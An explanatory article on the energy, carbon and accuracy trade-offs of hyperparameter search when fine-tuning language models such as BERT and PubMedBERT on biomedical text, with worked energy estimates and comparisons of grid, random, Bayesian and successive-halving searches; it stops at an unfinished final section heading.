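# Hyperparameter search for fine-tuned language models: energy, carbon and the accuracy gained, with biomedical text as the main example

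## What is tuned in fine-tuning, and why the runs add up

Hyperparameter search means training a machine-learning model several times under different settings and keeping the version that scores best. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training begins, such as the number of passes through the data. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output. One training run with one set of hyperparameters is a trial. For a language model that extracts facts from biomedical text, a trial usually takes minutes or hours on a single graphics processor (GPU) and uses little electricity. The electricity adds up because researchers commonly run tens of trials, and sometimes thousands, to produce one model.

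### Pretrained models and fine-tuning

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in 2018 and that biomedical researchers still adapt to their own tasks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining used 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, with no human labels. They picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage, hid most of them, and adjusted the model's parameters so that it could restore the originals from the text on both sides. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, and its pretraining took four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. BERT-large has 340 million parameters.

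The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. The user adds an output layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into an answer such as a category, and then trains all the parameters, old and new. This is quick because the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. Devlin and colleagues report that any result in their paper takes at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, or a few hours on a GPU.

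Biomedical text suits this split between pretraining and fine-tuning because unlabelled text is plentiful and labelled examples are scarce (Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Pre-trained Language Models in Biomedical Domain*, 2021). General models also handle its vocabulary badly. BERT breaks the drug name "naloxone" into four fragments and "acetyltransferase" into seven. Gu, Tinn and colleagues therefore built PubMedBERT from scratch on 14 million abstracts from PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, which took about five days on 16 GPUs (*Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, 2020). PubMedBERT is a domain-specific model, one whose pretraining text comes from a single field. BioBERT is another, but it starts from BERT and continues pretraining on biomedical papers. A developer pretrains a model once and publishes it, but everyone who downloads it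 has to fine-tune it again for each new task.

### The settings

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. A rate that is too high can erase what the model learned in pretraining, and one that is too low leaves the model barely changed when training ends. The batch size is the number of examples processed before each adjustment. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Warmup raises the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of a run; Gu and colleagues used it for the first tenth of the run and lowered the rate over the rest. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and dropout switches off a random fraction of the model's internal signals during training. Both reduce memorisation of the training examples.

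The seed is a number that sets a run's random choices, which are the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. The number itself is arbitrary, but changing it can change the score as much as changing a real setting does.

To choose among trials, researchers score each one on a validation set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training. They then score the chosen model once on a separate test set.

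Devlin and colleagues recommended batch sizes of 16 or 32, learning rates of 2, 3 or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and two, three or four epochs, with dropout fixed at 0.1. Running every combination, which is called a grid search, takes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 trials, and they thought it reasonable to run them all. Each further value multiplies the count, and later grids have grown:

- *The Word and the Way* (2026), a comparison of German medical language models, uses seven learning rates and four batch sizes, or 28 trials per task, and repeats them for every model it compares.
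- *Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations* (2025) keeps to Devlin and colleagues' ranges but adds batch sizes of 64 and 128, which makes 36 combinations. For smaller versions of BERT its grid has 75.
- *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which covers general-language tasks, also varies weight decay and reaches 160 combinations for each model.

Some searches are too large for a grid. For SciBERT, a model pretrained on scientific papers, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) allows any learning rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, eleven warmup lengths and 2 to 40 epochs. It uses a Bayesian search, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones.

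Even short fine-tuning runs can add up to many GPU-hours. In *OpenMed NER*, Panahi (2025) ran a 40-trial search over hyperparameters including learning rate and dropout. Fine-tuning runs took three to six minutes on one GPU, so 40 of them would take two to four hours. Training and scoring all 40 configurations on each of Panahi's twelve datasets would take 480 runs, or 24 to 48 GPU-hours, for a single pretrained model.

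### Four biomedical tasks

Named entity recognition (NER) means finding and labelling mentions of things such as diseases, genes or drugs. In "Insulin lowers blood glucose in patients with diabetes", a model that looks for diseases should mark "diabetes". Relation extraction means deciding whether a text states a particular link between two such mentions, for instance that a chemical activates a protein. In question answering, the model receives a research question with a PubMed abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. Document classification means assigning a whole text to categories, for instance labelling an abstract with the "hallmarks of cancer" it discusses (abilities that tumours acquire, such as resisting cell death).

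The usual score for NER and relation extraction is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model found). Gu and colleagues gathered datasets for all four tasks into a benchmark called BLURB, with these numbers of examples:

| Task | Dataset | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction | ChemProt | 18,035 | 11,268 | 15,745 |
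| Entity recognition | NCBI-disease | 5,134 | 787 | 960 |
| Document classification | HoC | 1,295 | 186 | 371 |
| Question answering | BioASQ | 670 | 75 | 140 |
| Question answering | PubMedQA | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The larger counts somewhat overstate the amount of data. The NCBI-disease figures count mentions, which come from only 793 abstracts, and the ChemProt training figure includes chemical-protein pairs labeled "no relation" by default because the annotators had not marked them.

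### Why small datasets make results sensitive

Labelling biomedical text takes expertise that crowd workers cannot easily supply. *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Tinn, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of BIOSSES, a set of 100 biomedical sentence pairs with similarity ratings from experts. A comparable general-language dataset has 8,628 pairs.

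A small training set allows few updates to the model. With 450 questions and a batch size of 16, an epoch has 29 updates, so a three-epoch run has fewer than 90, and the random starting point can still affect the result. A small validation set adds more noise. On PubMedQA's 50 validation questions, for example, one answer changes accuracy by two percentage points.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four general-language datasets, changing only the random seed. On the three datasets with 2,500 to 8,600 training examples, the standard deviation of the validation score was between 6 and 10 points on a 100-point scale. On the fourth, with 67,000 examples, it was 0.3 points. Part of the spread on the small datasets came from failed runs that did no better than always guessing the most common label.

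Ordinary settings show the same pattern. Devlin and colleagues had already noticed that datasets with more than 100,000 labelled examples were far less sensitive to hyperparameters than small ones. Within BLURB, Tinn and colleagues found instability on BIOSSES, BioASQ and PubMedQA, while the larger datasets were stable. How much a setting matters also depends on the pretrained model. On BIOSSES, which has 64 training pairs, raising the limit from 5 epochs to 100 improved the score of one biomedical model from 49.9 to 80.2. That model was pretrained with ELECTRA, an alternative to standard BERT pretraining. A model with standard BERT pretraining gained less than a point from the same change, going from 92.6 to 93.5.

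Gu and colleagues, by contrast, reported that validation scores were "not very sensitive to hyperparameter selection" as long as the values stayed in a sensible range. Results in *From BERT to T5* (2026), a study of entity recognition, help reconcile the two positions. Learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ gave BERT validation F1 scores of 82.1 and 81.2, while 10⁻⁴ gave 74.2 and 10⁻⁶ gave 77.8. On that dataset, a poor learning rate lowered F1 by four to eight points from the best score, while the two reasonable rates differed by about one point. If this is typical, a search mostly helps avoid bad values, and a few trials may provide most of the benefit. This is only one dataset, though, and on the smallest sets a one-point difference could easily come from the seed.

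Repeating training with different random seeds also multiplies the number of runs. Gu and colleagues averaged five runs for each result, and ten on the three smallest datasets. They wrote that tuning every model separately on every dataset would have taken a "prohibitive" amount of computation, so they tuned a few representative models and used the same settings for the rest.

### Compute, energy and carbon

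Compute, energy and carbon are three measures of these runs that are easy to confuse. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications) or, more loosely, in GPU-hours. Energy is the electricity used for that calculation, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). Carbon is the greenhouse gas emitted in generating that electricity, measured in CO2 equivalent (CO2e), the mass of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

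*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for one translation model whose training takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. On eight P100 GPUs in an average US data centre, training uses 316 kWh and emits 136 kg of CO2e. On eight of Google's TPU v2 chips in its Iowa data centre, it uses 40 kWh and emits 19 kg. Most of the saving comes from chips that do more work per watt. Some comes from the data centre's lower power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy divided by the energy its computers use, which was 1.11 against an average of 1.59. The Iowa grid's carbon intensity was slightly higher than the US average, at 478 grams of CO2e per kWh against 429. If Google's hour-by-hour purchases of clean electricity on the same grid count, the emissions drop to about 3 kg, so the highest figure for the same computation is more than 40 times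 the lowest.

### Three factors in the cost of a result

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, proposed that researchers report efficiency and value it alongside accuracy, and summed up where the cost of a result comes from in one relation:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

The computation needed to produce a result (R) grows in proportion to the computation needed to process one example (E), the size of the training set (D), and the number of hyperparameter experiments (H). Doubling the number of experiments therefore doubles the computation, but Schwartz and colleagues cite evidence that performance rises only with the logarithm of that number.

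They acknowledged that E can change with the settings and that the relation leaves out the number of epochs. This omission matters a good deal for fine-tuning because people tune that number too. Gu and colleagues allowed between 2 and 60 epochs, so their longest trials took about 30 times as much computation as their shortest.

In biomedical fine-tuning, the choice of pretrained model largely fixes E, and scarce labels keep D small. That leaves H for the person running the search to choose, and it has no inherent upper limit.

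### The 2019 estimate and its correction

The best-known estimates of emissions from experimentation come from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They estimated that training one language-processing pipeline emitted 39 pounds of CO2e (18 kg), and that the tuning and experiments behind it emitted 78,468 pounds (about 36 tonnes), about 2,000 times as much.

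The pipeline was LISA, Strubell's own system for analysing sentence grammar. The larger figure came from the project's logs. Over 172 days the team ran 123 small grid searches, totalling 4,789 jobs and 9,998 days of GPU time. Jobs lasted from three minutes (a crash) to nine days. The factor is 2,000, lower than the number of jobs, because the average job took about 52 hours and a full training needed 120.

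This total covers the whole research project, including dead ends, so it is a poor guide to the computing needed to tune an existing model. Strubell and colleagues estimated separately that tuning the finished pipeline for a new dataset would take 24 jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, but this figure is quoted much less often. Each of those jobs was also far longer than a BERT fine-tuning run.

Their paper also gave a still larger figure, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate model designs to find a good one. A group at Google had used such a search to find a translation model called the Evolved Transformer. Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone who had run the search, corrected the figure in 2021. The search had used a smaller model, which needed 2.3 times less computation per step, and batches one eighth the size,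 whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed that each candidate was a full-size model. Correcting this alone lowers the estimate to 15.2 tonnes for the same GPUs in an average US data centre, nearly 19 times less. With the chips, data centre and electricity that Google used, it is 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original figure.

The correction does not change the LISA figure, which came from logs of real jobs. In Schwartz and colleagues' relation, the estimate for the architecture search had the right number of training steps but the wrong E. Anyone who multiplies the number of trials by the energy used in a full training run can make the same mistake, because many searches cut their trials short or run them on less data.

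## Estimating the cost of a search before running it

An estimate has to start from the trials that the search will actually run, at their real length. For fine-tuning, the sum is Schwartz and colleagues' relation in units of energy, with the epochs included:

search energy ≈ energy per example × number of training examples × total epochs

The energy per example is the energy used to train on one example once. The total epochs are summed over all trials, since trials in one search often differ in length. *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining* (2026), a study of forecasting models, uses a quicker rule in which a search over K configurations adds roughly K training runs. This rule works only if the run multiplied by K is of average length.

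Repeating the search multiplies the total by the number of pretrained models under comparison, the number of seeds and the number of folds. In cross-validation, researchers split the data into, say, five folds and train five times, holding out a different fold each time. Scoring on the validation set adds some computation too, but it needs only the forward pass, which takes about a third of the computation of training on the same example. On ChemProt, with 11,268 validation examples and 18,035 training examples, scoring after every epoch would add about a fifth to the training computation.

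Whoever plans the search knows most of these numbers in advance. The energy per example is the exception.

### What a BERT run costs

Wang, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, measured the energy used in fine-tuning on eight general-language datasets. They also pretrained BERT-base from scratch on the same machine for direct comparison. Pretraining on books and Wikipedia took 357 hours on four RTX 8000 GPUs and used 368 kWh. Fine-tuning took between 1 and 112 minutes on one of those GPUs, with settings typical for each task. They measured energy with software and raised the readings by 5.9% after checking them against a wall meter.

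| Dataset | Task | Epochs | kWh per run | Runs equal to one pretraining | Padded length (tokens) | kWh per 1,000 examples, one epoch | kWh per billion padded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Inference between sentences | 3 | 0.008 | 45,109 | 128 | 0.00109 | 8.5 |
| CoNLL-2003 | NER | 3 | 0.021 | 17,886 | 53 | 0.00049 | 9.2 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 3 | 0.081 | 4,540 | 40 | 0.00040 | 10.0 |
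| IMDB | Sentiment | 5 | 0.151 | 2,441 | 128 | 0.00121 | 9.5 |
| CoNLL-2012 | NER | 3 | 0.207 | 1,778 | 65 | 0.00060 | 9.2 |
| SQuAD v1 | Question answering | 2 | 0.537 | 685 | 336 | 0.00304 | 9.0 |
| SQuAD v2 | Question answering | 2 | 0.795 | 463 | 336 | 0.00302 | 9.0 |
| MNLI | Inference between sentences | 3 | 0.938 | 392 | 90 | 0.00080 | 8.9 |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it. The energy per 1,000 examples is for a single epoch. MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, so one epoch uses 393 × 0.00080 = 0.31 kWh, and three epochs use the 0.94 kWh in the table.

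One pretraining run used as much energy as 392 fine-tuning runs on MNLI, or 45,109 on RTE, a much smaller dataset for the same kind of task. A search narrows the gap because it fine-tunes the model many times. The 18-trial grid that Devlin and colleagues recommended averages three epochs per trial, so it would use about 17 kWh on MNLI. Matching the energy of pretraining would take 22 such grids on MNLI or about 2,500 on RTE.

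### Why tokens predict energy better than examples

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A GPU processes a batch of texts as a rectangular block of tokens, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter texts until they match the longest. The GPU does much the same arithmetic on padding as on words, so a batch of 32 sentences whose longest has 90 tokens takes about as much computation as 32 sentences of 90 tokens each.

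In the measurements, energy per example varies 7.6-fold across the eight datasets, but energy per padded token stays between 8.5 and 10 kWh per billion. Ignoring the padding makes the prediction inaccurate. The median SST-2 sentence has 10 tokens, while the longest sentence in a batch averages 40. If tokens are counted by median length, SST-2 appears to need four times as much energy per token as IMDB.

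Wang and colleagues found that running time predicted energy just as well. Their RTX 8000 machine drew close to 500 watts on all eight tasks, so an hour of fine-tuning used about half a kWh. But the running time isn't known before the first run, and for hyperparameter sweeps they recommend estimating energy from token counts, including padding.

The token count should come from the model's own tokenizer, because general BERT splits drug and enzyme names into many more pieces than PubMedBERT does. The count also depends on the code, since some scripts pad every text to one fixed length instead of to the longest in the batch. On CoNLL-2003, a fixed length of 128 would mean 2.4 times as many tokens.

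For larger models, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded GPU power during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and derived a more detailed rule:

energy per token ≈ c₁N + c₂S + c₃ / (A × B × S)

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, S is the padded sequence length, B is the batch size and A is the number of batches accumulated before each model update. The constants depend on the hardware and the type of model. The c₁ term covers passing a token through the network. The c₂ term grows with sequence length because the model compares each token with the others in its sequence. The last term spreads the fixed overhead of an update over its tokens. The rule was tested by leaving out one batch size, sequence length or model size at a time, refitting the constants and predicting the missing measurements. The predictions were close to the measured values.

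In the fitted values for one setup on Nvidia's H200, raising the batch size from 1 to 8 cuts energy per token by more than half, and going from 8 to 32 saves only another 13%. Energy per token is lowest for sequences of around 600 tokens, about twice as high at 128, and 50% higher at 2,048 than at 512. None of this shows up clearly in BERT's range of 40 to 336 tokens, where a flat rate of about 9 kWh per billion padded tokens is good enough for the RTX 8000.

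### A worked example

DUVEL is a collection of text fragments for training models to spot pairs of gene variants that together cause a disease. Nachtegael, De Stefani and colleagues (2024) ran a grid search for each model they fine-tuned on it. The grid covered 3, 5 and 10 epochs, five learning rates and two warmup ratios, with the batch size fixed at 16, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 trials. Each epoch setting occurs in ten trials, so the total is 10 × (3 + 5 + 10) = 180 epochs per model.

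Suppose someone applies this grid to 10,000 short sentences for entity recognition, at the CoNLL-2003 rate:

- one epoch: 10 × 0.00049 = 0.0049 kWh
- one search: 180 × 0.0049 = 0.88 kWh
- five pretrained models with three seeds each: 15 × 0.88 = 13 kWh

Pretraining BERT takes as much energy as about 400 searches at 0.88 kWh each, or 28 runs of the whole five-model comparison.

The 13 kWh estimate is for running every trial with all three seeds. Searching with one seed and running only the winning configurations twice more would use 4.9 kWh, even if every winner were a ten-epoch trial. Five-fold cross-validation of the full design would use about 53 kWh, because each of the five repetitions trains on 80% of the data.

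Published projects can be much larger than this. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026), a study of image models, needed around 1,000 fine-tuning runs and 3,700 GPU-hours. Its emissions estimate implies about 2,600 kWh, or seven times the energy used to pretrain BERT.

### The estimate beside DUVEL's run times

The real DUVEL search differs from the example. Its training set has 6,553 fragments, fewer than 10,000, but a fragment can span several sentences and up to 256 tokens. Nachtegael and colleagues compared four models, three of them the size of BERT-large. They report no energy figures, but the chosen configurations took 13 minutes 45 seconds for the base-size model with five epochs and 24 to 25 minutes for each large model with three.

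If those are times for single runs, an epoch took 2.75 minutes on the base model and about 8.2 minutes on a large one. The 180 epochs of the grid would then take roughly 8 hours on the base model and 24.5 hours on each large model, or 82 hours in all. For a large model, the K-runs rule gives 30 times the published run, or only 12 hours. That is about half the grid's time, because the winning configuration happened to be one of the shortest.

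The server held four GTX 1080 Ti cards, each rated at 250 watts. The base model's search would use 2.1 kWh with one card at full power and 8.3 kWh with all four, but the paper does not say how many cards a run occupied. The token method gives 2.7 kWh if every batch was 256 tokens long. That is 6,553 × 256 × 180, or 302 million tokens, at 9 kWh per billion. The short-sentence rate would have given 0.6 kWh, which is too low by a factor of nearly five. The token estimate agrees reasonably well with the one-card estimate, but this is a loose check because the two describe different GPUs and the 250 watts leave out the rest of the server.

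*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) measured this kind of error on servers with Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Multiplying GPU-hours by the GPU's rated power gave estimates that differed from the measured energy by 21.8% on average. Using the whole server's rated power gave estimates that were off by 42.4%. The GPU-based estimate serves as a lower bound and the server-based estimate as an upper bound.

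### Longer texts and different GPUs

Sequence length affects the estimate more than any other factor in the BERT data. Running 180 epochs over 10,000 examples uses 0.88 kWh if the examples are short sentences and 5.5 kWh at the SQuAD rate, where the padded length is 336 tokens. Tasks with whole abstracts as input, such as question answering over PubMed, are nearer to the higher figure.

A newer GPU lowers the energy use. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning runs on a machine with A100 GPUs, where MNLI took 0.356 kWh instead of 0.938 and SQuAD v1 took 0.171 instead of 0.537. The saving was proportionally smaller on short texts. CoNLL-2003 went from 0.021 to 0.011 kWh, which would bring the worked example down to about 0.5 kWh. *LLM-PowerTrace* found that the later H100 and H200 use less energy per token than the A100, although they draw more power. GPU-hours measured on one type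 of card are therefore a poor guide to the energy used on another.

The effect on energy use of adding GPUs to a single trial is less predictable. When Wang and colleagues split the same batches over four GPUs, some runs used about twice as much energy as on one GPU. With batches four times as large, energy use was usually similar to that of one GPU, and lower on long texts. In *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) found that using more GPUs raised the total energy of fine-tuning BERT models even though the runs finished sooner. For short biomedical sentences, it is sensible to assume one GPU per trial, with any spare GPUs running other trials.

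### Larger models

In the DUVEL runs, the large models have 3.1 times as many parameters as the base model and take 3.0 times as long per epoch. Wang and colleagues found that DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, needed nearly 50% less energy than BERT. Both results suggest that energy grows roughly in proportion to model size.

Zoubeirou a Mayaki, however, fitted a formula to 410 configurations of BERT, varying depth, width and the way the work was split over GPUs, and found that doubling the computation raised energy by only about 15%. The formula explains about 85% of the variation. The measurements come from small runs, of 0.001 to 0.1 kWh, on a server with eight older GPUs, and a small model may leave much of such a GPU idle. Because the study measured energy per epoch, its result does not affect the practice of multiplying by the number of epochs. It does call for caution when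 applying a per-example figure from one architecture to another, and timing a single epoch of the actual model is a quick way to check the figure.

Published figures for fine-tuning models larger than BERT are still sparse, according to the review *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The most useful set for medical text comes from *Tug of Watts* (November 2026), in which Sudhi, Billi and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models on 29,078 medical questions using one A40 GPU. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA takes roughly two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, based on the operation counts in *LLM-PowerTrace*.

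| Model | Run time (minutes) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46 | 0.255 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62 | 0.353 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 | 0.450 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 108 | 0.617 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 142 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3 4B | 182 | 1.071 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 181 | 1.072 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 238 | 1.367 |
| Qwen3 8B | 344 | 1.986 |
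| Qwen3 14B | 466 | 2.752 |

The largest model scored highest on the medical questions but used 40 times as much energy as the smallest. Thirty trials like these would use about 2 kWh with Gemma 3 270M and 83 kWh with Qwen3 14B. Average power stayed between 323 and 356 watts, so nearly all of the difference in energy comes from running time.

Size alone does not determine the running time, though. The two 8B models differ almost twofold, and Qwen3 0.6B used more energy than Llama 3.2 1B. This may be partly because some runs trained for longer than others. Each run could last up to five epochs but stopped early if the validation loss failed to improve in five consecutive checks. The totals do not distinguish a slow model from one that trained for longer, so they are better for estimating a whole run than a rate per example.

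Other settings can affect energy use more than the choice of model. *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports 7.58 kWh for fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, 37 times the figure in the table for the same model. That study trained for 15 epochs on four A100 GPUs, on different data, and used an online calculator to estimate energy from the hours used, whereas Sudhi and colleagues monitored power during the run.

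### Training steps

A training step is one update of the model, and the number of steps grows with the amount of data and the number of epochs. Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, compared the effects of step count and model size. In federated learning, several data holders, or clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. The study simulated 50 clients on one GPU. In each of 50 rounds, five clients trained for either 10 or 100 steps, and the software averaged their results. The simulations used models of 135 million and 360 million parameters on three types of GPU.

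The number of local steps accounted for 91.2% of the variation in energy on the A40, 87.8% on the A100 and 84.8% on the RTX 6000 Ada. Model size accounted for less than 10% on each GPU. These percentages partly reflect the experiment's design, which varied steps tenfold and model size only 2.7-fold. Ribeiro and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the A100 runs were less accurate than the others for reasons they did not identify.

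In the study, training for ten times as many steps used six to eight times as much energy. The ratio is below ten because loading the model, averaging and saving use energy however short the training is. If the remaining energy use is proportional to the number of steps, this fixed part made up roughly 20 to 45% of the energy of the short runs. A per-example energy rate taken from long runs will therefore underestimate the energy used by a search made up of very short ones. On the A40 and the RTX 6000 Ada, the extra steps added almost no accuracy on the study's task, finding anomalies in computer logs.

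Adding an epoch value to a grid changes the average length of the trials as well as their number, whereas adding a learning rate or warmup ratio changes only their number. In the DUVEL grid, the ten trials with ten epochs account for 100 of the 180 epochs, so dropping them would leave 20 of the 30 trials but only 44% of the energy.

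## Choosing a search method and making each trial cheaper

Some search methods save energy by training for fewer epochs in total, either because they need fewer trials or because they stop poor trials early. Training a smaller model, or only part of a model, uses less energy per epoch.

### Four ways to spend 27 trials

Suppose a researcher is tuning the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of a disease-recognition model and can run 27 trials of up to nine epochs each. An epoch over the 10,000 short sentences in the earlier worked example uses about 0.0049 kWh.

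A grid search with three values for each of three hyperparameters has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 trials. Each trial runs for all 9 epochs, so the search trains for 27 × 9 = 243 epochs and uses 1.2 kWh. No trial depends on another, so they can all run at once if there are enough GPUs. Adding a fourth hyperparameter with three values would triple the training epochs and energy use.

A random search draws each value at random from a range, for instance any learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. It also trains for 243 epochs, but it covers the important hyperparameters better, because usually one or two matter far more than the rest. If only the learning rate matters, the grid tests three learning rates nine times each, while the random search tests 27 different ones. If a tenth of the possible combinations are good enough, the chance that every random trial misses them is 0.9²⁷, or about 6%, with 27 trials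 and 39% with nine, however many hyperparameters there are.

A Bayesian search starts with a few random trials. It fits a statistical model to the results, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for any untried setting and an uncertainty for that prediction. A formula called an acquisition function then ranks the untried settings. One of the simplest is the probability of improvement:

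PI = Φ((μ − best) / σ)

Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its standard deviation, "best" is the highest score so far and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best F1 is 82, a setting close to earlier good ones might have a prediction of 82.5 ± 0.5, and one in an unexplored region 81 ± 2. Their chances of beating 82 are 84% and 31%, so the search trains the first, adds its result to the data and refits the statistical model. Always choosing the safer setting can leave the search stuck near a mediocre one, so other acquisition functions give more weight to uncertain regions. Each choice depends on earlier results, so the trials mostly run one after another. Running all 27 trials in full still takes 243 epochs, so the search saves energy only if the researcher stops it sooner.

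Successive halving starts many trials and drops the worst at set points. The usual version keeps half each time. With 27 trials it is convenient to keep a third:

| Stage | Trials running | Epochs added |
|---|---|---|
| Up to epoch 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Epochs 2 and 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Epochs 4 to 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | | 63 |

This is about a quarter of the epochs in the full grid, but only if each surviving model is saved so that training can resume. If the code restarts the survivors from scratch, the total is 81 epochs.

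Successive halving has to wait until every trial reaches the first cut, so one slow trial can leave the other GPUs idle. Its asynchronous form, ASHA, avoids the wait. Whenever a GPU is free, ASHA continues a trial that ranks in the top third of those that have reached the same stage so far, or starts a new trial if there is none. Early decisions are based on few results, so ASHA usually continues a few more than nine trials past the first epoch. In the worst case, where each new trial beats all the earlier ones, it continues 25 and trains for 215 epochs in total. On a single GPU there is no waiting to avoid, so plain successive halving is the better choice.

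| Method | Epochs | kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Grid or random search, 27 trials | 243 | 1.19 |
| Bayesian search, stopped after 12 trials | 108 | 0.53 |
| Successive halving, first cut after 1 epoch | 63 | 0.31 |
| ASHA, same cuts | 63 to 215 | 0.31 to 1.05 |
| Successive halving, first cut after 3 epochs | 135 | 0.66 |

The last row is included because one epoch is often too early to drop trials in fine-tuning. If warmup takes the first tenth of the run, as in Gu and colleagues' work, a cut after one of nine epochs compares models that have only just reached their full learning rate. Running all 27 trials to epoch three and continuing nine of them to epoch nine takes 27 × 3 + 9 × 6 = 135 epochs, still 44% fewer than running every trial in full. Small validation sets also make early cuts less reliable. On PubMedQA, which has 50 validation questions, an early cut would depend largely on chance.

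### What the energy comparisons measured

Yarally, Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Energy-Efficient Practices in Deep Learning Training*, compared grid, random and Bayesian search. They trained three small neural networks to classify images, using one dataset of clothing and another of small colour photographs, and tuned three or five settings of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Each search ran for 64 rounds, and each round trained a network eight times for 25 epochs with one combination of settings. The full grid had up to 3,125 combinations, so the grid search used a sample of 64.

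Bayesian search reached the highest accuracy in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On average, its accuracy levelled off after 27 rounds, compared with 36 for grid search and 39 for random search. The largest difference was on the colour photographs, where one network reached 68% with Bayesian search, 60% with random search and 58% with grid search. Many of the other differences were only one or two percentage points. Neither grid nor random search was consistently better, but Yarally and colleagues recommended random search over grid search because a grid becomes unmanageable as the number of hyperparameters grows.

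Stopping at 27 rounds instead of 64 would have saved 58% of the training. But 27 is the average round at which the searches levelled off, with a range of 4 to 47, and a researcher can recognise the plateau only after running past it.

The comparison uses the number of rounds, not the measured energy of each search. The number of rounds is a fair substitute for these networks, since the energy of a run varied by only about 1% between settings in a separate experiment. However, every run had 25 epochs, whereas fine-tuning searches often vary the number of epochs.

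The ranking of the methods probably carries over to text better than the figure of 27 does. These networks were trained from scratch, and some settings left them little better than guessing. A pretrained model with a known range of sensible learning rates has less room to improve. *Model Fusion through Bayesian Optimization in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Over six general-language tasks, Bayesian searches of 8 to 20 trials per task averaged 89.3, against 88.9 for a grid search. The gain ranged from 0.05 points on the largest dataset to 0.8 on the smallest.

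SM2 is a version of successive halving that takes energy into account when it drops trials. Geißler, Liu and colleagues, in *Spend More to Save More (SM2)*, start with eight batch sizes. Each one trains for an exploratory epoch on a random quarter of the data, while the software reads the GPU's power and tests 20 learning rates to find the largest stable one. Each batch size then gets a score:

score = 0.75 × performance + 0.25 × (½ × energy + ½ × learning rate)

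All three terms in the score are on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower energy use and a higher learning rate raise the score. The search drops the lower-scoring half of the batch sizes, trains the rest for five epochs on all the data, and repeats until one batch size is left.

Geißler and colleagues compared this with the same search scored on performance alone and with a single ordinary training run. The figures are in watt-hours:

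| Task | Search on performance alone | Search with energy in the score | One ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 49.7 | 45.8 | 26.0 |
| Household electricity use | 28.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
| Language modelling on Wikipedia text | 48.5 | 40.7 | 69.4 |

Including energy in the score reduced energy use by 8%, 47% and 16% on the three tasks. Final performance was unchanged on the first two but worse on the third, a text task. The text trials had nearly the same perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word) early in training, so energy use determined which ones continued.

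The paper also reports that the search used as much energy as 1.76, 1.11 and 1.70 ordinary runs on the three tasks, but only the first figure is right. The other two are inverted, since 14.8 divided by 16.4 is 0.90 and 40.7 divided by 69.4 is 0.59. A search that uses less energy than one ordinary run suggests that the ordinary run had an inefficient batch size or trained for longer. The comparison therefore does not show how much energy SM2 would save someone who already uses a sensible batch size.

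None of the three tests involved fine-tuning, and the scoring would have to change to suit it. The lowest learning rate SM2 tried, 0.001, is 20 times the highest value that Devlin and colleagues recommended for BERT. SM2 also rewards high learning rates, which are risky for a pretrained model. Measuring energy during the first epoch of each trial would work just as well for BERT, and a researcher could use the readings to choose between settings with equal scores.

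### Language models that propose trials

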